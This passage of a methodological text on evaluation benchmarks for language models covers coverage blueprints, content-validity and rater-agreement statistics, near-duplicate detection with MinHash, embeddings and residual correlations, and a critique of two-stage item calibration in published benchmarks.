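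Coverage in a real case is much more lopsided. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the 22 model capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight or replicate itself. If each question counts toward one category, the effective number of categories is between 2.3 and 2.9, depending on how the remaining 7.2% is spread.

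The effective number doesn't depend on which families are large. It would still be 3.7 if the retained honesty set had 27 items on deceiving others and none on admitting ignorance. Curators therefore also need to measure how far the set is from the blueprint, which they can do by counting the items they would have to replace. The four families below target in the honesty set are short by 6, 5, 4 and 6 items, so curators would have to replace 21 of the 60 items.

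Weighting the cells can also help. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports coverage as a share of employment, so a task that many people do at work counts for more than a rare one. By this measure, its tasks cover 70.1% to 95.2% of the employment that uses each skill. Weighted by target share, the retained honesty set covers 90% of its blueprint rather than five sixths, because the missing family's target was only a tenth of the items.

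All these measures take the items' relevance for granted. To check it, the American psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio in 1975. Each of N experts says whether an item is essential to the construct, and n of them say yes:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 do, it is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. Small panels need a high threshold because items can more easily reach a given ratio by chance. If ten experts voted by coin toss, each item would have about a 5.5% chance of reaching at least 0.6, so about three of 60 items would do so.

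The ratio applies to one item at a time, so it does not protect against gaps or repetition. Before anyone writes items, curators can also ask the same experts to rate the task families in the blueprint and name any that are missing.

### Axes and empty cells

Besides its task family, each item has a role for the assistant (such as advising a customer or reporting to a manager), a setting (such as a hospital or a bank), a level of stakes, a format (such as multiple choice or a long conversation), and a language. Auditors call these features axes.

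The format of an item can change the result. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which many of the models' preferences reversed when the researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A benchmark that uses one format throughout would not detect these reversals.

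Requiring an item for every combination of axes is rarely practical, because the cells soon outnumber the items. Six families, five roles and three levels of stakes make 90 cells. A 60-item set leaves at least 30 of them empty, and would fill only about 44 if its items were assigned to cells at random. Adding language as a fourth axis, with three languages, makes 270 cells.

*PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of 100 tasks for AI agents working with health records, spans 21 medical subspecialties and 14 subtypes of task. That makes 294 possible combinations, at least 194 of which must have no task. The paper reasonably summarises the distributions over specialties and task types separately, but a benchmark can cover every specialty and every task type and still have gaps in the combinations. For instance, if all the high-stakes items belonged to one task family, nobody could tell whether a low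 score on them came from the stakes or from the type of task.

The builders can instead aim to cover every pair of feature values, which takes fewer items than filling all 90 cells of the grid. There are 30 pairs of family and role, 18 of family and stakes, and 15 of role and stakes. Thirty items can cover all 63 if the builders write one for each pair of family and role, and rotate the stakes so that every family and every role appears at all three levels. With 60 items, they can do this twice.

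Measuring performance on a pair takes far more items than covering it. If a family has ten items and a model passes about half of them, the standard error of its pass rate is about 16 percentage points. A blueprint should therefore set a minimum number of items for any family whose score the builders intend to report, and use the other axes to vary the items within each family.

### Variety within a family

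Suppose the 27 retained items on admitting ignorance comprise 24 medical questions, two legal questions and one about cooking. The effective number of settings is only 1.5, and a model trained to be careful about medicine could do well on nearly all the items. Varying the settings would correct this, but it wouldn't restore the missing family on deceiving other people. Covering more families supports the claim that the benchmark measures honesty, while varying the settings supports the narrower claim that a model admits ignorance in general, not only on medical questions.

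Curators can easily mistake varied scenarios for broad coverage. Lin lists "domain undersampling" among the threats to validity and gives the example of a study of moral reasoning that uses only variants of the trolley problem, the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Writers can move this dilemma to a hospital or a self-driving car and change every name and number. The items will look varied, and text-similarity methods may find little overlap between them, but they all pose the same trade-off and leave out other moral questions, such as those about caring for a relative or keeping a promise.

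Items with nearly identical text can also test different behaviours. For example, two items may differ only in one sentence that shows whether the assistant knows the answer to the user's question. The assistant should answer in one item and admit it doesn't know in the other.

A rater can check whether items belong to the same task family by summarising the decision in each one in a single sentence, leaving out the names, setting and numbers. If two items have the same summary, they probably do. This takes some judgement, since a vague enough summary ("the assistant should be honest") would fit every item.

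Even a full grid can omit content that its axes don't describe. For the science benchmark, Schroeder and colleagues asked a co-author who had taught science for ten years, and had not helped generate the items, to review 240 of them. She judged that 236 matched their curriculum standards. But none contained a graph or diagram, and none required interpreting data, which some of the standards call for. The blueprint had axes for subject and cognitive level but not for scientific practice. She rejected items for similar reasons. One item asked for the unit of frequency, whereas its standard was about how a wave's amplitude relates to its energy.

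### Where a blueprint comes from

Builders can derive the list of families from theory or an existing classification. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, takes its top level from the chapters of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and divides them into clusters of diseases. An official list is hard to adjust to fit the items already available, but it was drawn up for another purpose. ICD-10 organises diseases rather than a doctor's tasks, so a benchmark could cover every chapter and never test whether a model can explain a diagnosis to a patient. A list derived from theory also has gaps, because it leaves out behaviour that nobody has described yet.

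Expert panels can fill some of these gaps. *MedHELM* showed 29 clinicians a draft with 21 subcategories and 98 tasks. The clinicians matched 96.7% of the subcategories to the intended categories, which suggests that the headings were clear but not that the list was complete. Their feedback is better evidence about completeness, since *MedHELM* then expanded the list to 121 tasks. However, experts know their own field best and may not foresee mistakes that only a language model would make.

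Records of real use show what people ask for and how often. They underrepresent concealed misuse and tasks that users no longer attempt because models do them badly. The users may also be unrepresentative. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matched published instructions for AI agents to occupational tasks and found that the instructions covered nearly the full range of occupations, but most contributors were technically sophisticated early adopters.

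Some builders use software to cluster their items by text and treat the clusters as families. This is quick and can reveal a theme that the experts overlooked. But like factor analysis, it can't reveal a family that the pool lacks, and the clusters tend to follow subject matter and vocabulary rather than behaviour.

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) avoided the first of these limits by using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, each labelled with a concept. They measured how strongly the items of ten benchmarks activated each feature. Discussion of English football was among the most heavily covered concepts. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts, about 1%, entirely, and one of the least covered was keeping professional boundaries when a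 user asks for roleplay.

The method can find concepts that the pool lacks, but only if they are in the autoencoder's dictionary. Someone must also decide which gaps matter. A language-model judge labelled 4.9% to 34.5% of the concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. Because the calculation uses the text of the items, it detects what an item mentions, which may differ from what the item makes a model do.

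For most benchmarks, the sensible order is to draft the task families from theory, have experts add to them, and then use clusters and records of real use to look for omissions.

The target shares need a separate decision. Equal shares are a common default, but they are also a choice. One alternative is to use O\*NET's survey ratings of how important each task is to an occupation. *Who Delegates to AI?* found usable ratings for 17,951 of the 18,797 tasks. Wang and colleagues compared benchmarks with employment and total pay. Computer and mathematical work dominates the agent benchmarks but accounts for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve it.

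Frequency in real traffic is a poor guide to how many items each task family needs when the rare families are the dangerous ones. For example, a safety benchmark that matched real traffic would contain almost no requests for help with a weapon. Its builders would do better to set a minimum size for such families and report their results separately.

### How 445 benchmarks chose their items

The largest survey of these practices is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmark papers cited earlier for its figure on uncertainty estimates. The team began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert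 reviewers read those and kept 445. One reviewer per paper then answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark measured, where its items came from, how it scored them and what its authors claimed.

According to the review, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring. About half of these definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The review's text gives 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) suggest slightly more than half. In 61.2% of cases, the papers described what they measured as having several parts, so listing task families would have been a natural next step.

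The reviewers also recorded how each benchmark's authors chose its items. In 12.3% of papers, the authors relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking items from whatever datasets were easy to obtain. One passage of the review says another 27.0% did so in part, but a different passage gives 27.0% as the total, so the overall figure could be 27% or 39%. Some 17.1% of papers used at least some random sampling, and 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling, in which the authors define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items within it. Targeted sampling is the closest category to a blueprint, though it doesn't require fixing the proportions in advance.

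Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition, to illustrate the danger of choosing benchmark problems for convenience. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of these problems is therefore a poor test of how well a model handles large numbers.

The review covers only papers at the six conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review. It was also hard to do consistently, which matters for content audits in general.

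### Whether raters agree

Two competent auditors can sort the same items differently, but they can measure their disagreement and publish it. This is the better reply to critics who see the disagreement as a reason to rely on item statistics instead, though item statistics also depend on judgement, because someone chooses the models in the matrix and names the trait.

Raw agreement is too generous, since raters who guess will sometimes match. The Brennan–Prediger kappa corrects for this:

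kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and k is the number of possible labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. If the raters in the honesty example agree on 170 of the 200 items, P is 0.85 and k is 6, so kappa is 0.82.

Bean and colleagues had a second reviewer independently assess 46 of their papers. Kappa averaged 0.52 over all the questions, a moderate level of agreement, but was only 0.12 for the sampling method and 0.07 for whether the paper defined what it measured. On the definition question, the two reviewers gave the same answer for 54% of the papers. Reviewers who said "yes" at random 78% of the time would have agreed on about 66% of them. The headline figures on definitions and sampling are therefore among the least reliable in the review, and small differences between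 them mean little.

Low agreement usually means that a definition is vague and that the builders should rewrite it and label the items again. Publishing every item's label along with the rules also helps, because readers who disagree can change the labels and repeat the count. In the honesty example, the builders could move each of the 30 disputed items to the other rater's family. If this closes no gap in coverage, the disagreement has no practical importance.

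The same checks apply when a language model does the labelling, as it must for very large pools. Wang and colleagues compared their labelling model with two human annotators on 90 examples and report about 90% agreement. Prandi and colleagues validated theirs against 597 human-labelled questions, but their totals still look odd. All the questions in BBQ, one of their six benchmarks, were written to detect social bias, yet labels other than hallucination and unreliability make up only 7.2% of the average. If each question has one label and each benchmark counts equally, fewer than half of the relevant BBQ questions can have been labelled as bias.

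Two raters who use the same blueprint can agree on every item without noticing that the blueprint omits a task family. At least one reviewer should therefore work from the definition of the behaviour alone and list what a benchmark of it ought to contain before seeing the blueprint.

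## Finding and removing near-duplicate items

A content audit may place 44 items in the family "admitting a mistake" even though a dozen are versions of one item. Repetition builds up easily in a candidate pool because writers reuse templates and language models that write items tend to return to the same situations. Items can repeat each other's wording, situation or responses, as in these invented pairs from the honesty pool.

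| What repeats | One item | The other item | Detection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "You deleted the wrong file and the user asks what happened" | The same sentence with "folder" instead of "file" | Hashing of word sequences |
| Situation | The same file-deletion item | "A customer can't find her report. You erased it by accident." | Embeddings or a language-model judge |
| Responses | A question about the dose of a drug that doesn't exist | A question about who won an election that never took place | Residual correlations |

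### What copies do to the statistics

Suppose a benchmark has ten items and every pair correlates 0.2 across models. Cronbach's alpha is 0.71. The builders then add a copy of each item, which correlates 0.9 with its original and 0.2 with everything else. The variance of the total score is now 110, so

α = 20/19 × (1 − 20/110) = 0.86

The benchmark looks much more reliable but has no new content. Ten new items that correlated 0.2 with every other item would have raised alpha only to 0.83, less than the copies did.

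The copies add almost no precision. If the trait explains all the correlation between the original items, adding the copies raises the total score's correlation with the trait from 0.845 to 0.853, whereas ten new items would have raised it to 0.913.

Copies also distort the ranking of items. In the original set, every item has an item-rest correlation of 0.37. If the builders add four copies of one item, and all five versions correlate 0.9 with one another, the item-rest correlation rises to 0.74 for those five and drops to 0.34 for the other nine items. A curator who kept the top five items would keep five versions of one question. The 2PL model has a similar weakness, because the fitted trait shifts toward whatever the copies share, which raises their estimated discrimination.

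The correction for related models in a panel also works for related items. Suppose 100 items fall into 20 groups of five, and a model's scores correlate 0.8 within groups and not at all between them. The design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of the average score, is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 100 items give as much information as about 24 independent items (100/4.2). For a model that passes half of them, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 if the items were independent.

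Some published benchmarks contain groups of related questions. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) derives 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry from 21 simulation scenarios, an average of 9.5 per scenario. If scores correlated just 0.2 within scenarios of equal size, the 200 questions would measure accuracy about as precisely as 74 independent ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42% without tools, and its 95% confidence interval would widen from about ±7 percentage points to about ±11. The 0.2 is an assumption, but the paper does report results by scenario to avoid treating the questions as fully independent. It identifies each scenario by the first paragraph of the question, which is an easy way to find groups when writers reuse an introduction.

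### Repeated wording

To find copied text, a program can split each item into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. It then divides the number of distinct sequences that two items share by the number of distinct sequences found in either item. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, runs from 0 to 1. Each version of the file-deletion sentence has nine sequences. The two versions share six and contain twelve distinct sequences in total, so their similarity is 0.5.

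A pool of 10,000 items has about 50 million pairs, too many to compare comfortably this way. MinHash, a method that the computer scientist Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, speeds up the search:

1. A hash function turns every word sequence into an effectively random number, and the program stores only the smallest number for each item.
2. The program repeats this with, for example, 128 different hash functions, so each item ends up with a list of 128 numbers.
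3. The share of positions at which two lists match estimates the Jaccard similarity, with a standard error of about 0.04.

This works because the smallest number across both items is equally likely to come from any of their sequences. The two items have the same smallest number only if that overall smallest number comes from a sequence they share, and the chance of that is their Jaccard similarity.

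To avoid comparing every pair of lists, the program can cut each list into 16 blocks of eight numbers and compare only items whose lists match on at least one whole block. Two items with a similarity of 0.8 have about a 95% chance of such a match, while two with a similarity of 0.5 have about a 6% chance.

The right threshold depends on the length of the items. Changing one word in the eleven-word sentence reduced the similarity to 0.5, but changing one word in the middle of a 200-word scenario would reduce it only to 0.97. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore miss the file and folder items and flag two long scenarios that differ only by the word "not". Curators should also remove instructions that every item shares, because they make unrelated items look alike.

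### The same situation in new words

Comparing word sequences does little to match the items about the deleted file and the erased report, which share almost no words. An embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, can place such items close together because it learned from how people use words. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

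An embedding similarity score comes without reasons and can mix style with substance, whereas a language-model judge can produce reasons for its scores. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 rate pairs of questionnaire items on three features of form (format, sentence structure and shared vocabulary) and three of meaning (theme, sentence meaning and emotional tone). One pair scored 16 out of 30 for form but 6 for meaning. Both items followed the pattern "I feel this when my partner does that", but one was about a partner who comes too close and the other about a partner who is away too much.

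Judging all 50 million pairs in a pool of 10,000 items would be expensive. A curator can instead use embeddings to find each item's ten nearest neighbours and send only those pairs to the judge, at most 100,000 in total. Huang and colleagues cite work on matching educational standards in which the correct match was among the five nearest candidates 95% of the time.

The curator still needs a similarity threshold, and the best way to set one is to read a few dozen pairs of items at each of several levels of similarity. This should show roughly where pairs stop being duplicates and merely share a topic.

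### Different texts, same responses

Two items can draw similar responses simply because both measure the trait. To find repetition beyond that, the analyst has to remove the trait's contribution first. The psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a statistic for this in 1984, known as Q3:

1. Fit an item response model, such as the 2PL.
2. For each language model and item, subtract the predicted chance of a pass from the actual score. If the predicted chance is 0.7, a pass leaves a residual of 0.3 and a failure leaves −0.7.
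3. Correlate the residuals of two items across the language models.

If the trait explains everything the two items share, Q3 should be close to zero, usually slightly below. A clearly positive value indicates local dependence, meaning the responses agree more than the trait can explain. A common rule is to flag pairs whose Q3 is at least 0.2 above the average for all pairs.

In the ten-item example, an item and its copy correlate 0.9, and the trait accounts for 0.2 of this. In a simple linear model, their residual correlation is (0.9 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.88. Two excellent items that each correlate 0.9 with the trait and share nothing else have a raw correlation of 0.81 but a residual correlation of zero. A filter that used raw correlations might therefore delete one of the best items in the pool.

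Q3 needs many models, because even with 100 models a residual correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. In a pool of 1,000 items with no local dependence, about 11,000 of the 499,500 pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance. Q3 is therefore better for checking suspicious pairs than for searching a whole pool. If text methods flagged 500 pairs, only about 11 of them would exceed 0.2 by chance.

Two items may also have a high Q3 because they describe the same situation, or because they share an answer format, a wrong reference answer or a second trait. In a fit to the whole honesty pool, the questions about the imaginary drug and the imaginary election might have a high Q3 only because both belong to the family "admitting ignorance". The analyst should therefore fit each family separately before treating Q3 as a sign of duplication. Removing obvious copies before fitting also helps, because a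 large group of copies can shift the estimated trait toward what they measure and so lower the Q3 values between them.

### Whether similar texts draw similar responses

Huang and colleagues tested how well text similarity predicts local dependence. They used 36 items from a questionnaire about attachment in romantic relationships, which 35,278 people had answered on a five-point scale. They fitted a graded model with a single trait and compared the residual correlations for the item pairs with three measures of similarity. The judge's ratings, weighted 70% on meaning, had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the residual correlations, compared with 0.06 for cosine similarity and −0.10 for BLEU, a machine-translation measure of shared word sequences.

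This is weaker evidence for the judge than it appears. The study computed cosine similarities from word counts, not from the neural embeddings that most curators would use. The judge also received the BLEU and cosine values before giving its ratings.

Fitting a single trait is a bigger problem, because the questionnaire measures both anxiety about relationships and avoidance of closeness. In the fitted model, all 18 anxiety items have discriminations below 0.5, while 17 of the 18 avoidance items are above 1.3. (The exception is probably scored backwards, because agreeing with it signals low avoidance but Huang and colleagues don't list it among the items they reversed.) The fitted trait is therefore mostly avoidance, and the variation that the anxiety items share remains in the residuals.

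A judge could do well on this test just by telling anxiety items from avoidance items. When Huang and colleagues grouped the items by the judge's ratings for a simulated adaptive test, two of the four groups contained only anxiety items and the other two only avoidance items. The correlation of 0.50 may therefore largely reflect the two traits the questionnaire was designed to measure, rather than repetition in how the items present them. Fitting the two traits separately would show how much of the correlation remains.

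The test-takers were also people, and all the items came from one attachment scale. Language models may respond to other features of an item, such as the position of the right answer. A judge is still a sensible way to find reworded situations, but a curator should check its ratings against Q3 within a few families of the actual pool.

### Choosing from a similarity graph

Near-duplicates often form chains. If item A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C are different, the curator should delete B and keep the other two. To extend this idea to a whole pool, the curator can build a similarity graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that are too similar. The curator then looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Finding it exactly can take very long for a large pool. A common shortcut is to keep the item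 with the fewest lines, delete its neighbours and repeat.

In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) applied this method to four benchmarks covering science, academic knowledge, competition mathematics and instruction following, using the scores of 66 models. They tried six embedding models, three distance measures, six thresholds and four search programs. At the threshold they recommend, the method removed 37% to 45% of the items, and the model rankings had an average correlation of 0.99 with those on the full benchmark. At the lowest threshold, it removed about 90% of the items and the correlation was 0.91.

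However, the rule printed in the paper would select similar items. It joins two items when their distance is at or above the threshold, so items with no line between them are close together. Suppose A and B are near-duplicates at a distance of 0.1, and C is 0.8 from A and 0.9 from B. With a threshold of 0.5, the printed rule joins C to both. The largest set without lines is A and B, so the method keeps both near-duplicates and deletes the only different item. The correct rule joins items whose distance is below the threshold, which would keep C and either A or B.

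This may be only a mistake in the write-up, but the results don't show whether the program had it too. The average selection grew from about 70 items at the lowest threshold to 593 at the highest. Under the correct rule, a higher distance threshold would join more items and the selections would shrink. The growth is consistent with the printed rule, but also with a correct program that applied its threshold to similarity rather than distance. The paper also describes the selected prompts as mutually similar in one place and as never close in another. Kjorvezir and colleagues provide the code only on request.

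The correlation of 0.99 is not evidence that removing duplicates preserves rankings until someone checks the code. Even with the correct rule, the evidence would be limited, because the main results include no comparison with random selections of the same size. Kjorvezir and colleagues count high agreement with the full ranking as a success, but they also suggest that low agreement can be desirable as a correction of the benchmark's uneven coverage, so it is hard to say what result would count against the method.

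They set their thresholds as percentiles of the distances within each benchmark, which is unsuitable for finding duplicates. Even with the correct rule, selecting the closest 5% of pairs among 1,000 items would link about 25,000 pairs, whether or not the pool contained any duplicates. A fixed threshold that the curator has checked by reading pairs avoids this problem.

### A filter on text and responses

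In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) shrink benchmarks with a method called EssenceBench. They first go through the items in their original order and discard any item that is too similar to an earlier one in either its text embedding or the responses it draws. A search program then looks for a small subset of the remaining items that predicts the full benchmark's scores.

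On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the filter reduced the error in predicting the full score from a subset, especially for the smallest subsets. But the full score counts every copy of a repeated item, so a subset that predicts it well also reproduces the extra weight on repeated content. The result supports filtering as a way to shrink a benchmark, which is a different goal from balancing its content.

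The filter can also delete too much. Its printed formula compares each item with every earlier one, including those already discarded, so it would reduce the chain of A, B and C to A alone, even though C is different from A. Because the filter uses raw correlations, it can also flag two good measures of the same trait as duplicates. Wang and colleagues describe two problems with highly correlated responses, one about adding up gold and silver coins and the other about calculating a weighted test score. They attribute the correlation to multi-step numerical reasoning, which is a large part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

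### Which copy to keep

EssenceBench keeps whichever item comes first, so the order of the file decides. A curator can make a better choice by applying four criteria in order:

1. Discard any version with a wrong reference answer, unclear wording or a formatting fault.
2. Of those left, prefer the version that fills the thinnest cell of the blueprint, such as the only one set in a hospital.
3. If several are still tied, prefer the one with the most information at the trait levels that matter. Estimate this with only one version in the fit at a time, because copies raise each other's discrimination.
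4. Choose at random among any that remain.

If curators keep the deleted versions private, they can use them to test for memorisation. If a model passes the public versions of many items but fails the private ones, it has probably memorised the public set. After the deletions, the curators need to repeat the coverage counts and recalculate the item statistics.

### Small differences that matter

Filtering by a similarity threshold can delete items that differ only slightly in their text but test different skills. Wang and colleagues report that the most similar pair of texts in the school mathematics benchmark concerns three lockers. Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, and Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's. One problem gives the size of Timothy's locker as 24 cubic inches and asks for Peter's, which is 3. The other gives Peter's as 5 and asks for Timothy's, which is 40. Wang and colleagues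 treat the two as equivalent because they share an arithmetic structure. But the second requires working backwards, and a model that always divides would solve only the first.

Rules can pose the same difficulty. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether models could find and apply rules from long documents. The models often merged a game's movement rules for different travel paces, although each rule applies under its own conditions. If two items differ only in pace, a text filter would tend to delete one of them, and the benchmark could then no longer detect this mistake. Safety benchmarks have the same problem when a harmless request closely resembles a harmful one.

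The first safeguard is to compare the reference answers. If two items have similar texts but call for different behaviour, both should stay. The answers must differ in substance, since the two file-deletion items could name different files in their answers and still be copies. For the other pairs, the curator can combine text similarity with residual correlations.

| | High residual correlation | Low residual correlation |
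|---|---|---|
| **Similar text** | Probably a near-duplicate, so keep one | Read both, since the small difference may matter |
| **Different text** | Read both and look for a shared format, error or habit | Keep both |

EssenceBench deletes an item if either kind of similarity is high, so it treats three of these four cells alike. Requiring both to be high would protect more contrasts but miss some copies. When every current model passes both items, the scores don't vary, so responses don't help and the decision depends on reading the items.

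### Keeping paraphrases on purpose

Some benchmarks need near-duplicates because they measure consistency. Suppose a benchmark has 20 situations, each written in five wordings. Model X passes all five wordings of 18 situations and fails every wording of the other two. Model Y passes all five wordings of 10 situations and four of the five wordings of each of the other 10. Both score 90% overall, but X passes every wording for 90% of the situations, while Y does so for only 50%. Deleting the paraphrases would hide this difference.

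The builders should label each group of paraphrases in the released data, count it once in the main score and report consistency separately. They should also calculate the main score's uncertainty from the 20 groups rather than the 100 items. With a correlation of 0.8 within groups, five wordings require five times as many model runs as one but reduce the variance of the main score by only 16%, so paraphrases are rarely worth adding for precision alone.

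Groups of paraphrases also need special treatment in an item response model, because the correlation between wordings violates the assumption of independent responses. The builders can avoid this by entering each group as a single item with six levels, from zero to five passes, and fitting the graded model.

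## Screening first and auditing second in published benchmarks

Builders who use both item statistics and a content audit usually run the statistics first. A program can test thousands of items on a panel of models with little human effort, whereas experts have to read each item, so it seems sensible to show the experts only the items that passed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a panel of models on the whole candidate pool.
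2. Delete the items with poor statistics.
3. Have people check the survivors for gaps and repetition, and choose the retained set.
4. Recalculate the statistics on the retained set.

### What the screen leaves for the audit

The order matters because auditors can choose only from the items that pass the screen. Suppose the builders of the invented honesty benchmark keep the more discriminating half of their 200 items, and auditors then pick 60 of the remaining 100.

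| Task family | Target | Candidate pool | Survivors | Most the auditors can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a mistake | 15 | 44 | 24 | 15 |
| Admitting ignorance | 12 | 62 | 36 | 12 |
| Correcting a user's false belief | 12 | 50 | 28 | 12 |
| Reporting bad results | 9 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Disclosing a conflict of interest | 6 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusing to help deceive someone else | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

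The auditors can fill only 51 of the 60 places while following the blueprint. They must then fill the other nine with surplus items from the large families, ask for new items, or release a shorter benchmark.

Small families risk falling short of their targets even if the screen deletes items at random. If every item has a 50% chance of surviving, the family of 44 has about a 99% chance of keeping its target of 15 items, but the family of ten has only a 38% chance of keeping its target of six. To raise that chance to 95%, the builders would have to write 18 items for the family, three times its target. Builders who plan to screen first should therefore write the most spare items, relative to the target, for the smallest families.

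They can also let the auditors overrule the screen. If the screen only flags items and records why, an auditor can restore a sound item about deceiving others that was flagged only because it correlates weakly with items about something else.

### Two stages in a game-theory benchmark

Lin and colleagues describe a full version of this procedure in a short appendix to their paper on emotion. Their dataset of 17,255 scenarios combines seven games with matches of the board game Diplomacy, replays of the computer game StarCraft II, and invented workplace situations. The items measure tendencies, such as how readily a model cooperates.

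In Stage 1, they fitted each task family separately, using only responses collected without any emotional manipulation. They then made four checks:

- The model's predictions are close to the observed responses.
- Every item has positive discrimination.
- The thresholds of graded items are in the right order.
- The estimates stay nearly the same when the fit is repeated with different random seeds.

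A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Bayesian fitting usually draws random samples of plausible parameter values, so different seeds give slightly different estimates.

All seven families passed the first three checks but exceeded the limit on movement between seeds. Average movement was moderate, but at least one item in every family moved too far. Lin and colleagues concluded that the Stage 1 estimates were good enough for choosing items but that nobody should rely heavily on the exact values for single items.

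In Stage 2, they removed unstable or redundant items, leaving 78, then refitted each family and repeated the checks. In the table, a is discrimination, b is difficulty, and arrows point from Stage 1 values to Stage 2 values.

| Task family | Items kept | Average error | Lowest a | Stage 1 seed check | Largest Stage 2 movement in a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation Game | 12 | 0.022 → 0.018 | 0.30 → 0.52 | failed | 0.24, 0.19 |
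| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12 | 0.022 → 0.018 | 0.28 → 0.49 | failed | 0.27, 0.22 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 0.019 → 0.016 | 0.28 → 0.56 | failed | 0.21, 0.18 |
| Trust Game, trustee | 12 | 0.067 → 0.054 | 0.39 → 0.51 | failed | 0.24, 0.20 |
| Trust Game, trustor | 12 | 0.062 → 0.050 | 0.41 → 0.54 | failed | 0.22, 0.19 |
| Ultimatum Game, proposer | 10 | 0.029 → 0.024 | 0.33 → 0.47 | failed | 0.20, 0.17 |
| Ultimatum Game, responder | 10 | 0.021 → 0.018 | 0.27 → 0.46 | failed | 0.25, 0.21 |

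Lin and colleagues also used a content audit to choose the final items, with four criteria: coverage of the task families, diversity of roles and scenarios, stability across seeds, and no conceptual repetition. When several items filled the same niche, they preferred the one with better fit, better stability and a clearer contribution to coverage. They don't explain what they did when these preferences conflicted, for instance when the better-fitting item was the fifth one set in an office.

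Calibrating each family separately and keeping 10 to 12 items from each prevented any family from pushing out another, the way the refusal items did in the invented safety pool.

### What the second stage confirms

Some of the improvement in Stage 2 comes from having fewer items, because the largest movement in a group tends to increase with the number of items. If movements follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the largest of 1,000 is typically about 1.8 times the largest of 12, even though the items are equally stable. Similarly, deleting items tends to raise the lowest discrimination in a family. Lin and colleagues report neither the Stage 1 movements nor the limit they set, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing better items.

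Seed stability, even if perfect, also doesn't show that an estimate would be similar with other language models. If the seed affects only the fitting program, as the description suggests, differences between seeds are computational error that a longer run would reduce. The split-half test of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checks whether estimates hold across language models by refitting items on different ones.

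If Lin and colleagues restricted discrimination to positive values, as is usual, every item would pass their check for positive discrimination. They don't state whether they used this restriction.

The paper calls Stage 2 a confirmation but mentions no new responses. If Stage 2 refitted the responses used to select the items, an item that survived Stage 1 by luck would have looked good again. Holding back some models during selection would have made Stage 2 an independent test.

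The number of respondents is also unclear, because each repeated run of a model counts as a separate respondent. The paper's main results cover 23 models, eight of them from the Qwen family and none larger than four billion parameters. By default, Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next word, so repeated runs should be almost identical. If the calibration runs used greedy decoding too, the repeats mostly duplicated existing rows.

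Even if the estimates are right, the scores are imprecise. Twelve Prisoner's Dilemma items with an average discrimination of 1.23 give a standard error of at least about 0.47, on a scale where the standard deviation between respondents is usually about 1. The scores can separate a very cooperative model from a very uncooperative one, but not two similar models.

### Which games and scenarios remain

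The seven task families cover only five of the dataset's seven games, because the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game are each split by role. Those two games supply 44 of the 78 retained items.

The published calibration omits two games, the sealed-bid auction and the beauty contest, which account for 5,437 scenarios, nearly a third of the dataset. Lin and colleagues don't explain why. Bids and guesses are naturally numbers, which may have been harder to fit with their two statistical models. The auction appears in the paper's main results, so part of the evidence about emotion comes from items with no published calibration.

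Lin and colleagues also don't break the 78 items down by source, role or setting, so all ten Stag Hunt items could come from Diplomacy. At most 12 items can come from StarCraft II, since the dataset uses it only for the Escalation Game and the auction.

Repetition is equally hard to assess. When building the workplace scenarios, Lin and colleagues removed similar job titles by hashing and clustering, then removed scenarios with similar meanings. They describe no such step for the Diplomacy and StarCraft scenarios. For the final audit, they report no similarity threshold, count of deleted duplicates or measure of agreement between auditors.

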